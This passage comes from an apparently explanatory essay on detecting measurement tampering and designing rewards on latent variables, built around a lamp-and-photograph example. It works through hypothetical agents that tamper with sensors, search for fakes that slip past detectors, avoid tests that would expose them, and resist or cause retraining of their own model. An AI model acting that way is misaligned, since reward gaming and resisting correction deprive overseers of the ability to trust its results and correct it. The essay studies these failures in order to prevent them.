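| Diamond in a vault | Evidence probe (0.93), dirtiness probe (0.91), exclusion fine-tuning (0.89), and PACE also beat the baselines | Disputed, as explained below |
| Generated stories | The evidence probe did best, then dirtiness probing and PACE; exclusion fine-tuning did poorly | Well short of a nearly perfect ceiling |
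| Text properties | The evidence and dirtiness probes beat the baselines | Short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Nothing clearly beat the simplest baselines | Short of a ceiling that was itself low |

On the stories, the detector trained on true answers was nearly perfect. The language model's internal numbers therefore differ between real profits and forged ones, at least as GPT-4 judged them, and the difficulty is finding that difference without labels. Some probes trained on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they ranked fakes above real positives more often than not. They had learned some feature that goes with success in simple stories and with deception in complicated ones. Rewarding an agent according to such a probe would encourage it to tamper.

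The paper is inconsistent about the diamond results. Its results section says that none of the four techniques comes close to the ceiling, but its summary table says that all four nearly match it, and its discussion makes a similar claim. The researchers' post about the work, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, takes the more cautious view that no current technique comes close to training on true answers.

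The disagreement matters less than it seems, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. The evidence probe is therefore at most 0.07 below any possible ceiling, and it misorders about 1 in 14 random pairs of one real and one fake example. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the use. To act on the scores, a designer has to choose a threshold, and Roger and colleagues show how to do this without labels. They fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores, treated the lower-scoring curve as the fakes, and set the threshold to let 5 percent of fakes through. In fact, 3.8 percent passed the evidence probe and 3.5 percent passed the dirtiness probe.

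The filter also rejects some real positives. If the scores for fakes and real positives followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.93 with 3.8 percent of fakes passing would mean rejecting about 38 percent of the real positives. With one fake for every four real positives, as in the diamond training data, the filter would cut the share of fakes from 20 percent to about 1.5 percent. That improvement is worthwhile for someone who is cleaning up a fixed set of cases and can discard many real positives.

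Roger and colleagues wrote 76 templates for the more difficult actions in the diamond dataset and left a quarter of them out of each version of the training data. The detectors did about as well on actions built from the missing templates as on familiar ones, so they hadn't just memorised the tricks in the training data, though results varied between versions of the dataset. The detectors also did about equally well after the researchers replaced Python keywords with arbitrary letters. This suggests that they relied more on patterns in the dataset than on what the network knew about code, which makes it harder to predict how they would behave on less artificial material.

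### Why partial failures matter

The evidence probe did best on most of the datasets. It relies on an assumption by Roger and colleagues that failed tampering will often leave signs. For example, if an AI hacks only one of two cameras, the cameras will show different things. When an honest attempt to protect the diamond fails, the measurements usually agree, because the diamond is gone and all of them are negative.

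The diamond and story datasets have this property to a reasonable extent, but the other two don't. A program with an innocent mistake often passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement between tests is a sign of an ordinary bug. In the rewritten texts, measurements can disagree by chance. The poor results on these two datasets may therefore reflect a weakness in the methods or a mismatch between the datasets and real tampering, and Roger and colleagues leave the question open. They do expect their methods to fail seriously in some real cases.

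For the lamp, the assumption is plausible if the agent has to tamper with a camera, a thermometer and a light meter separately, but much less so if all three share one cable. Even a single camera can suffice if its pictures are detailed enough to show, for example, an edge exposed when the photograph slips. A sensor that reports only "bright" or "dark" gives readings too simple to contain such an inconsistency.

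Detecting tampering is also difficult when someone other than the agent attempts it. Suppose a thief attacks the cameras and the agent successfully defends them. The measurements could easily have disagreed, just as they could have in a case of successful tampering. A detector that looks for this possibility may therefore penalise the agent for defending the sensors.

In a comment on the post, a reviewer praises the benchmark but doubts that designers can build several robust measurements for most of the important tasks they would want an AI to do. The objection is fair, because the quality of a piece of research lacks the concrete signs of success, such as electricity meters, that the researchers' example of a power plant has. The lamp is also one of the easier cases to measure.

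### Later work on related problems

The same reviewer was disappointed that other researchers had used the benchmark so little, noting that the paper had only two citations at that point. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which a misleading feature always accompanies the right one in the training data. The data then can't determine which feature a network should use, just as untampered data can't determine whether a readout tracks the lamp or the picture. Daniels and colleagues propose learning a set of concepts instead of forcing the network to settle on one answer. For the lamp, such a set might contain both readouts. A designer could then look for a case where they disagree, but somebody would still need to know the right answer in that case.

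Another approach is to learn what a network's internal activity looks like in normal cases and flag departures from it. Researchers have tested this on *quirky* language models, which are trained to answer wrongly in certain contexts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports average AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.92 for a Mistral model on addition, subtraction and multiplication. On science questions and judgements of sentiment, the same model's averages were 0.52 and 0.49, about the same as guessing. Results also depended heavily on the model. On questions about population, the detectors averaged 0.91 for the Mistral model and 0.49 for one from Meta.

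The best individual detectors did much better, with perfect scores on all three arithmetic tasks for both models. But picking the best detector requires knowing which cases were abnormal, so the average is a better guide to what a designer could expect. These models have no sensors to tamper with, so the results don't apply directly to sensor tampering. They are still a reason not to expect a detector that works on the Python diamond task to also work on a lamp in a room.

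### Detectors under pressure from an agent

Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the benchmark's examples of tampering in advance, and no agent tried to get past the detectors. An agent that earns reward for every case the detector accepts is a harder test, because it can keep trying. If 3.8 percent of fakes pass the evidence probe and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries 100 different fakes has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one that passes, which it can then repeat. The filter left only 1.5 percent fakes in a fixed dataset, but it might leave many more in data produced by such an agent.

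Training against a detector can also remove the data that the detector needs. An agent that loses reward whenever its measurements disagree will learn to avoid disagreement, by doing the task honestly or by tampering more thoroughly. Either way, disagreements become rare, and the evidence probe has fewer examples to help it learn about new kinds of tampering. To get more examples, Roger and colleagues suggest having people stage partial tampering, which is easier than fooling every sensor at once. They also suggest collecting examples from a version of the agent trained with a weaker penalty for disagreement, in an environment where its tampering can do less harm.

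None of the experiments described here gives an agent both a reward computed from latent variables and the means to alter its own sensors. The closest proposal is from Roger and colleagues, as the next stage of their measurement-tampering work. They want to train an agent in a setting where tampering would increase its reward, use a detector to decide when to withhold that reward, and then measure whether the agent does the task well without tampering. This experiment would also show whether the agent understands the tampering, since it would have to carry it out rather than just read about it.

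## Whether a reward on latent variables still pays for tampering

Until someone runs such an experiment, designers can only reason about whether a reward on latent variables removes the incentive to tamper, and there is a short argument that it can't.

### The collapse argument

1. The model computes its latent variables from observations and actions.
2. A reward computed from latent variables is therefore a function of the history.
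3. The agent will seek whichever history scores highest among those it can bring about.
4. Tampered histories are among them, so the agent still has a reason to tamper, just as it would if the reward came from the picture.

If this argument is right, rewarding latent variables collapses into rewarding observations, so we can call it the collapse argument. The first three steps are true, but the fourth doesn't follow from them, because an agent may be able to produce a tampered history that scores very badly.

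In one short history of the lamp, the picture is dark, the agent chooses *repair*, and the picture turns bright. A second history is the same except that the agent chooses *press*. A reward that depends only on pictures has to treat the two alike. But the histories also contain the actions, and a model that has learned S (the button slides a photograph in front of the lens) can use them to compute a reward of 1 for the repair and 0 for the press. This reward is a function of the history, as the argument requires, and it gives the agent no reason to press.

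A weaker conclusion still holds. The reward is a function of the history, so if the same history can arise under both W (the button lights the lamp) and S, the reward must be the same in both cases. After one press and a bright picture, a reward of 1 is wrong if S is true, and a reward of 0 is wrong if W is true. Latent variables can't add information about the lamp that the history lacks. At best, they put the history's information into a form from which a readout can compute the right reward.

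### Utilities that are functions of the history

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) starts from the complaint that reinforcement learning can only define agents that maximise expected reward, which isn't what people want from them. Dewey describes an alternative, the *observation-utility agent*. Despite its name, this agent doesn't have an observation-based utility in the sense used so far, because its utility U scores the whole history, including the actions. After a history h, it picks the action a with the highest value of

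Σ P(h′ | h, a) · U(h′), with the sum running over all complete histories h′ that begin with h and a.

A reward-maximiser receives its reward from outside, so it gains by controlling the source. An observation-utility agent computes its utility U itself. It can still change h′ by faking a bright picture, but whether this raises U(h′) depends on the function the designer chose for U.

Any computable agent fits this description. Dewey shows this by giving a history the value 1 if every action in it is the one the agent would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. For an agent that always repairs the lamp, a history with even one press has the value 0. For any possible behaviour, honest or not, some function of the history produces it, so the fact that a reward is a function of the history isn't enough for the collapse argument to establish tampering.

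Everitt and colleagues use a similar construction to show that a reward based on the history can always prevent input tampering, provided that some fixed policy reliably performs the task. In their grid world with fake diamonds, the agent is rewarded only if it moves up, then right, and then stays where it is. They concede that this kind of reward has little practical use, because a designer who can write down the right policy would usually find it easier to program the agent to follow it. A useful reward function has to detect that the task is finished, whichever way the agent did it.

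The reply to the collapse argument is sound, but it shows only that a suitable function exists, and someone still has to find it. A learned model with a readout is one way to look for it, and its advantage over the raw history is convenience. As Everitt and colleagues note, a belief state contains no more information than the history, but it summarises what may be a very long record and includes everything the agent uses to plan.

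### The lamp under four designs

Suppose the lamp is dark and S is true, and the agent can choose between *repair* and *press*. *Repair* is worth 0.8 points under each of the following designs.

| What the reward depends on | Value of *press* |
|---|---|
| The brightness of the picture | 1 |
| The output of an encoder that reads one picture at a time | 1 |
| A belief state that keeps the record of actions | P(W), which is 0.9 before the *release* test and about 0.47 after it |
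| A belief state that is certain of S | 0 |

The encoder in the second row does no better than the raw picture, because identical pictures produce identical latent variables. Giving it many pictures wouldn't help if it still received no actions. If a tenth of the bright pictures in its training data were fake, it would represent the lamp as lit with probability 0.9 whenever a dark picture turned bright. *Press* always makes the picture bright, so it would earn 0.9, while *repair* does so 80 percent of the time and would earn 0.72 on average.

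With a belief state that keeps the actions, the value of *press* equals P(W), the probability that the button lights the lamp. The agent therefore does better by tampering exactly when P(W) exceeds 0.8, the value of honest work. A larger deduction for honest work lowers this threshold. With a deduction of 0.3 points per repair, it would be 0.5. P(W) is 0.47 after one *release* and a dark picture, as calculated earlier, so that single test would only just be enough to stop the agent from pressing.

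The agent that gives W a probability of 0.9 presses the button because it is mistaken about the world, and evidence can correct that mistake. The agent rewarded for bright pictures will still press the button even if it learns everything about the photograph, because its reward depends only on the picture being bright.

An agent with a belief-based reward also has a reason to look for that evidence. If it keeps pressing, it expects 0.9 points per step. Suppose instead that it presses once and then releases:

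- With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the picture stays bright. W is then certain, and *press* is worth 1.
- With probability 0.19, the picture goes dark. P(W) falls to 0.47, and the agent switches to *repair*, which is worth 0.8.

After the test, the agent expects 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.8 = 0.962 points per step. It expects to lose 0.09 points on the step when it releases, because the lamp may go out even under W. Each later step gains 0.062 points, so the total gain exceeds the loss within two further steps.

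The agent's average belief after the test, 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.47, is 0.9, the same as before it. This holds for any observation and any agent that updates by Bayes' rule. A reward equal to the probability that the lamp is lit therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid the action that would expose the photograph.

### The analysis of belief-based rewards

Everitt and colleagues analyse a form of Hibbard's proposal that fits the last two rows of the table. The readout computes the reward from the belief state, so observations affect the reward only through the agent's beliefs.

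They use causal influence diagrams, which have an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. An agent, however capable, can have a reason to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions to that variable and on to a reward. Such a chain doesn't guarantee that the agent has a reason, since the arrows show only that an effect is possible.

Most of the analysis concerns changes to the model. Suppose the model represents 90 percent confidence that the lamp is lit as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A readout that returns the first number would then give 0.9 under the old model and 0.1 under the new one, so the agent would start to earn more for a dark lamp. Everitt and colleagues call the resulting change in the agent's preferences time-inconsistency. They consider two kinds of agent, both of which score future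 events using the model they have now:

- A *TI-considering* agent expects to choose its later actions using the later model. By Claim 8 of the paper, it may have a reason to preserve its current model. The chain of arrows runs from its present action to the later model, then to its later action, to the lamp, and finally to the reward as the present model would compute it.
- A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will choose all its later actions using the present model. No chain of arrows then passes through the later model, so by Claim 9 the agent has no reason to influence it.

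Both claims assume that the readout is fixed and the model is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Privacy is a strong assumption if people inspect the model. Suppose an engineer regularly checks the latent variable for the photograph and shuts the agent down whenever its value is high. The model then affects what happens to the lamp through the engineer as well as through the agent's actions, and the agent may have a reason to change the model to keep the variable low. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

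Claim 9 covers tampering with the model but not with the camera. In the diagram that combines all the methods, arrows still lead from an action to the condition of the sensors, then to the observation, the belief state and the reward, so the diagram doesn't rule out sensor tampering. Whether tampering raises the reward depends on what the belief state contains and how the readout decodes it, as in the lamp example.

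The paper states the same condition explicitly, concluding that belief-based rewards solve input tampering, but only if the readout correctly identifies from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise, the agent may be able to earn reward by reaching belief states that the readout wrongly classifies as task completion. Claim 9 makes this condition easier to meet, because when an agent leaves its model alone, a designer can study the relationship between hidden states and belief states without the agent changing it.

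Even with a good model and a careful designer, the agent may still have a reason to reach belief states where the readout is wrong, influence the model's later training, or stop observing.

### Belief states that the readout misreads

The clearest misreading is a readout attached to the wrong variable, such as the picture, but a readout can also distort the right variable. Suppose the designer gives the agent one point whenever the lamp is more likely lit than dark. With P(W) at 0.9, *press* earns a full point at every step, and the agent gains by tampering whenever P(W) exceeds 0.5, even though honest work is worth 0.8.

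Rounding also makes the agent avoid evidence. If it runs the *release* test, it expects 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.8 = 0.962 points per step afterward, compared with 1 if it never runs the test. It therefore has a reason to keep the button pressed and never find out about the photograph. This incentive comes entirely from the readout, since the model hasn't changed.

A readout that returns the probability itself removes this incentive, but the designer then has to check that the probabilities are accurate, including in situations where the agent may have tampered. If the readout returns 0.9, the lamp should be lit in about nine of ten such cases, and someone has to look behind the photograph each time to see whether it is. With 100 cases, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to tell 0.9 from 0.8. Checking twenty kinds of tampering this way would take 2,000 inspections.

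A readout that gives accurate probabilities on inspected cases may be inaccurate elsewhere, and an agent that searches for high reward will tend to find the cases where it is wrong. The designer can collect labels for the belief states that the agent reaches and retrain the readout on them, but the agent can then move on to other belief states where the readout is wrong. Withholding reward from belief states unlike any that people have labelled is safer, but it discourages new, legitimate ways of lighting the lamp. Making belief states easier to interpret would reduce both problems, but Everitt and colleagues leave it to future experiments whether training can do this.

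### Retraining the encoder and keeping the readout

A model that keeps learning will eventually train on data from tampered sensors. Suppose its latent variables start as the earlier pair (ℓ, d), where ℓ indicates a lit lamp and d indicates a photograph hiding a dark one, and the readout returns the first number. After retraining on many pictures taken with the photograph in place, the encoder stores the picture's brightness, ℓ + d, as the first number and d as the second. The new pair contains the same information, so the model predicts as well as before.

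| Situation | Old latent variables | Old readout | New latent variables | Old readout on the new latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit lamp, clear lens | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Dark lamp, clear lens | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Dark lamp behind the photograph | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |

The agent is still certain of S, but *press* is now worth 1 to it instead of 0. The change doesn't show up in the training loss or in a test of the readout on untampered pictures, whose latent variables are the same as before.

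The remedy is to refit the readout whenever the encoder changes. If retraining turns the latent variables z into z′ = Mz for an invertible matrix M, and the old reward was w·z, then the same reward is now w·M⁻¹z′. A designer can estimate M without new labels by running both encoders on the same stored histories. But the histories must include a photograph in front of a dark lamp, because otherwise M will look like the identity matrix and the designer will keep the old readout.

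Refitting works only if the new encoder still represents the lamp. It may stop doing so once the photograph is glued to the lens, in which case the designer would have to return to an earlier encoder.

Training on data without any tampering can also undo what the model has learned. Suppose the network trains only on the most recent 10,000 steps. An agent that has learned S stops pressing, so after 10,000 repairs the training data contain no presses or releases. The network's prediction for *press* can then drift. If it drifts to "lamp lit", the agent will start pressing, and its new data will again contain no releases to correct the prediction. For a single button, permanently keeping a few recorded tests in the training data should be an easy way to prevent this, but it isn't possible for tampering that nobody has tested.

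### Influencing the model's later training

An agent that foresees retraining may want to cause it or prevent it. Suppose an agent certain of S has 100 steps left. If it presses during the first ten, its developers will retrain the encoder on the resulting pictures, and the old readout will reward bright pictures from then on. The table compares the TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents with a standard agent, which plans to maximise the rewards it will actually receive.

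| Agent | Expected total if it presses for ten steps and causes the retraining | Expected total if it repairs throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 + 90 × 1 = 90 | 80 |
| TI-considering | 0 + 90 × 0 = 0 | 80 |
| TI-ignoring | 0 + 90 × 0.8 = 72 | 80 |

The standard agent tampers to change its own model. It gets no reward for the first ten steps, because the current readout correctly represents the lamp as dark, but it gets enough reward later to make up for this. The TI-considering agent foresees that it will press after the retraining, and its present model assigns no reward to pressing. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will go back to repairing.

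Now suppose the developers will retrain after ten steps whatever the agent does, with the same result. The standard agent expects 98 points instead of 80, so it favors the retraining. The TI-considering agent expects 8 points with the retraining and 80 without it, and would give up as many as 72 points to prevent it. Here its resistance protects the lamp, but it would also resist a correction if its present readout were faulty. The TI-ignoring agent plans for 80 points either way and doesn't interfere with the retraining, but afterward it presses too, and the lamp is lit for only about eight steps.

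An agent that plans with its present model therefore has no incentive to cause harmful retraining, but if such retraining comes about in another way, only the developers can prevent the harm. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar choice for changes to the reward function. A TI-considering agent is preferable if protection against accidents matters more, and a TI-ignoring agent if the users' ability to make changes matters more. They add that a TI-ignoring agent optimises a hypothetical objective, which may restrict how developers can train it. Among existing algorithms, Q-learning probably ignores such changes, and some variants of SARSA may take them into account.

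Another remedy removes the agent's influence over what the training produces. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that pursues the reward function its users would have arrived at if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. For the lamp, the safe policy could be a script that presses, releases and repairs in a set order while someone watches the lamp. The agent would then be rewarded according to the readout this script would have led to, so its own presses couldn't change the readout in its favour. Predicting this readout can take a lot of computation. The agent may also disregard a real correction that its users wouldn't have made under the script.

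### Labels that the agent can steer

The readout may keep learning during operation, from labels or rewards that people give. Dewey's paper also proposes agents that learn their utility. The LessWrong discussion *value learners and wireheading* describes such an agent as having a distribution over utility functions and a rule for updating that distribution from the agent's history. The agent doesn't rewrite the rule, but its actions partly determine the history the rule uses.

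Everitt and Hutter show with a chess example how an agent could exploit this. The agent considers two utility functions. Losing is worth −1 under the true one, which has probability 2/3, and 1 under the other. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent loses on purpose and alters its reward sensor to show 1, so that the evidence favors the goal that is easier to achieve. Only the second function predicts a reward of 1 in a lost position, so the agent becomes certain of that function and values its loss at 1.

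Their remedy restricts which actions the agent may take. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to, its model of its sensors and its beliefs about the utility function give the same probability for each reward it may observe. In the lost position, the beliefs give a reward of 1 a probability of 1/3, but the altered sensor shows 1 with certainty, so the agent can't take the action that alters it. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position.

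The restriction prevents the agent from expecting an action to shift its beliefs about utility in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change a person's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Someone who looks while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes breaks this rule. So does an agent that puts a photograph in front of its lens and counts the bright picture as evidence about its goal.

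They credit a version of the principle to Stuart Armstrong. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when certain agents have a reason to influence their own value learning, and presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

Everitt and Hutter also tested the restriction in a small simulation with 20 states, each of which combined one of five conditions of the world with one of four settings of the reward sensor. A standard agent always chose a state in which the sensor showed the maximum reward of 3. In most versions of the simulation, the restricted agent could choose only states with an unaltered sensor. The simulation was designed to match the theory it confirms, and the agent took only one action, so the result doesn't show how the restriction would work over a long period of learning.

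The designer has to provide some states in which the sensor is certainly intact, so that the agent's two sets of probabilities start out in agreement. Two such states were enough in the simulation, which had ten possible utility functions and seven levels of reward. How closely the probabilities need to agree in practice is an open question. A trained network's probabilities would rarely match exactly, so a strict rule could forbid nearly every action, while a loose one might allow some tampering.

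### When observing no longer pays

An agent with a perfect readout and a fixed model can still have a reason to cover its camera. Everitt and Hutter note that altering a signal can never make it more informative, and they expect their agent to prefer better information. In the case covered by Hibbard's Proposition 3, this preference is strong enough to keep the agent from using the delusion box. But an agent loses nothing by not looking if no observation would change what it does, as the earlier example of free repairs showed.

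Suppose the lamp goes out after every step, repairs carry no penalty, and the camera uses energy worth 0.01 points. The agent will then switch the camera off and repair the lamp at every step, expecting 0.8 points each time. Its belief that the lamp is lit with probability 0.8 is correct, so it hasn't deceived itself. But if the bulb later breaks permanently and the model doesn't allow for this, the agent will keep collecting 0.8 points per step even though the lamp no longer lights.

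Everitt and colleagues suggest giving the reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task, which encourages the agent to produce histories that make this clear. Suppose the readout gives one point if the probability that the lamp is lit is at least 0.95, and zero otherwise. A blind repair leaves the probability at 0.8, so the agent gets nothing. If the agent looks through a clear lens after each repair, it sees a lit lamp 80 percent of the time and gets 0.8 points on average, so it has a reason to keep the camera on. The rule also stops an agent with P(W) at 0.9 from collecting reward just by pressing.

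The agent now earns nothing for work that no sensor can confirm, even if it probably succeeded. An agent that cleans several rooms would neglect those without a camera. The rule also brings back the rounding problem, at a higher threshold. If P(W) is 0.96, pressing earns a full point per step. A *release* test has a 13.6 percent chance of a dark picture, which would lower P(W) to about 0.71 and force the agent to go back to repairs. The agent expects about 0.97 points per step after a test and 1 point without one, so it has a reason never to release the button.

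A designer could take this decision away from the agent by having a timer release the button at random moments. This would work only if the agent couldn't reach the timer and the designer knew which button to release.
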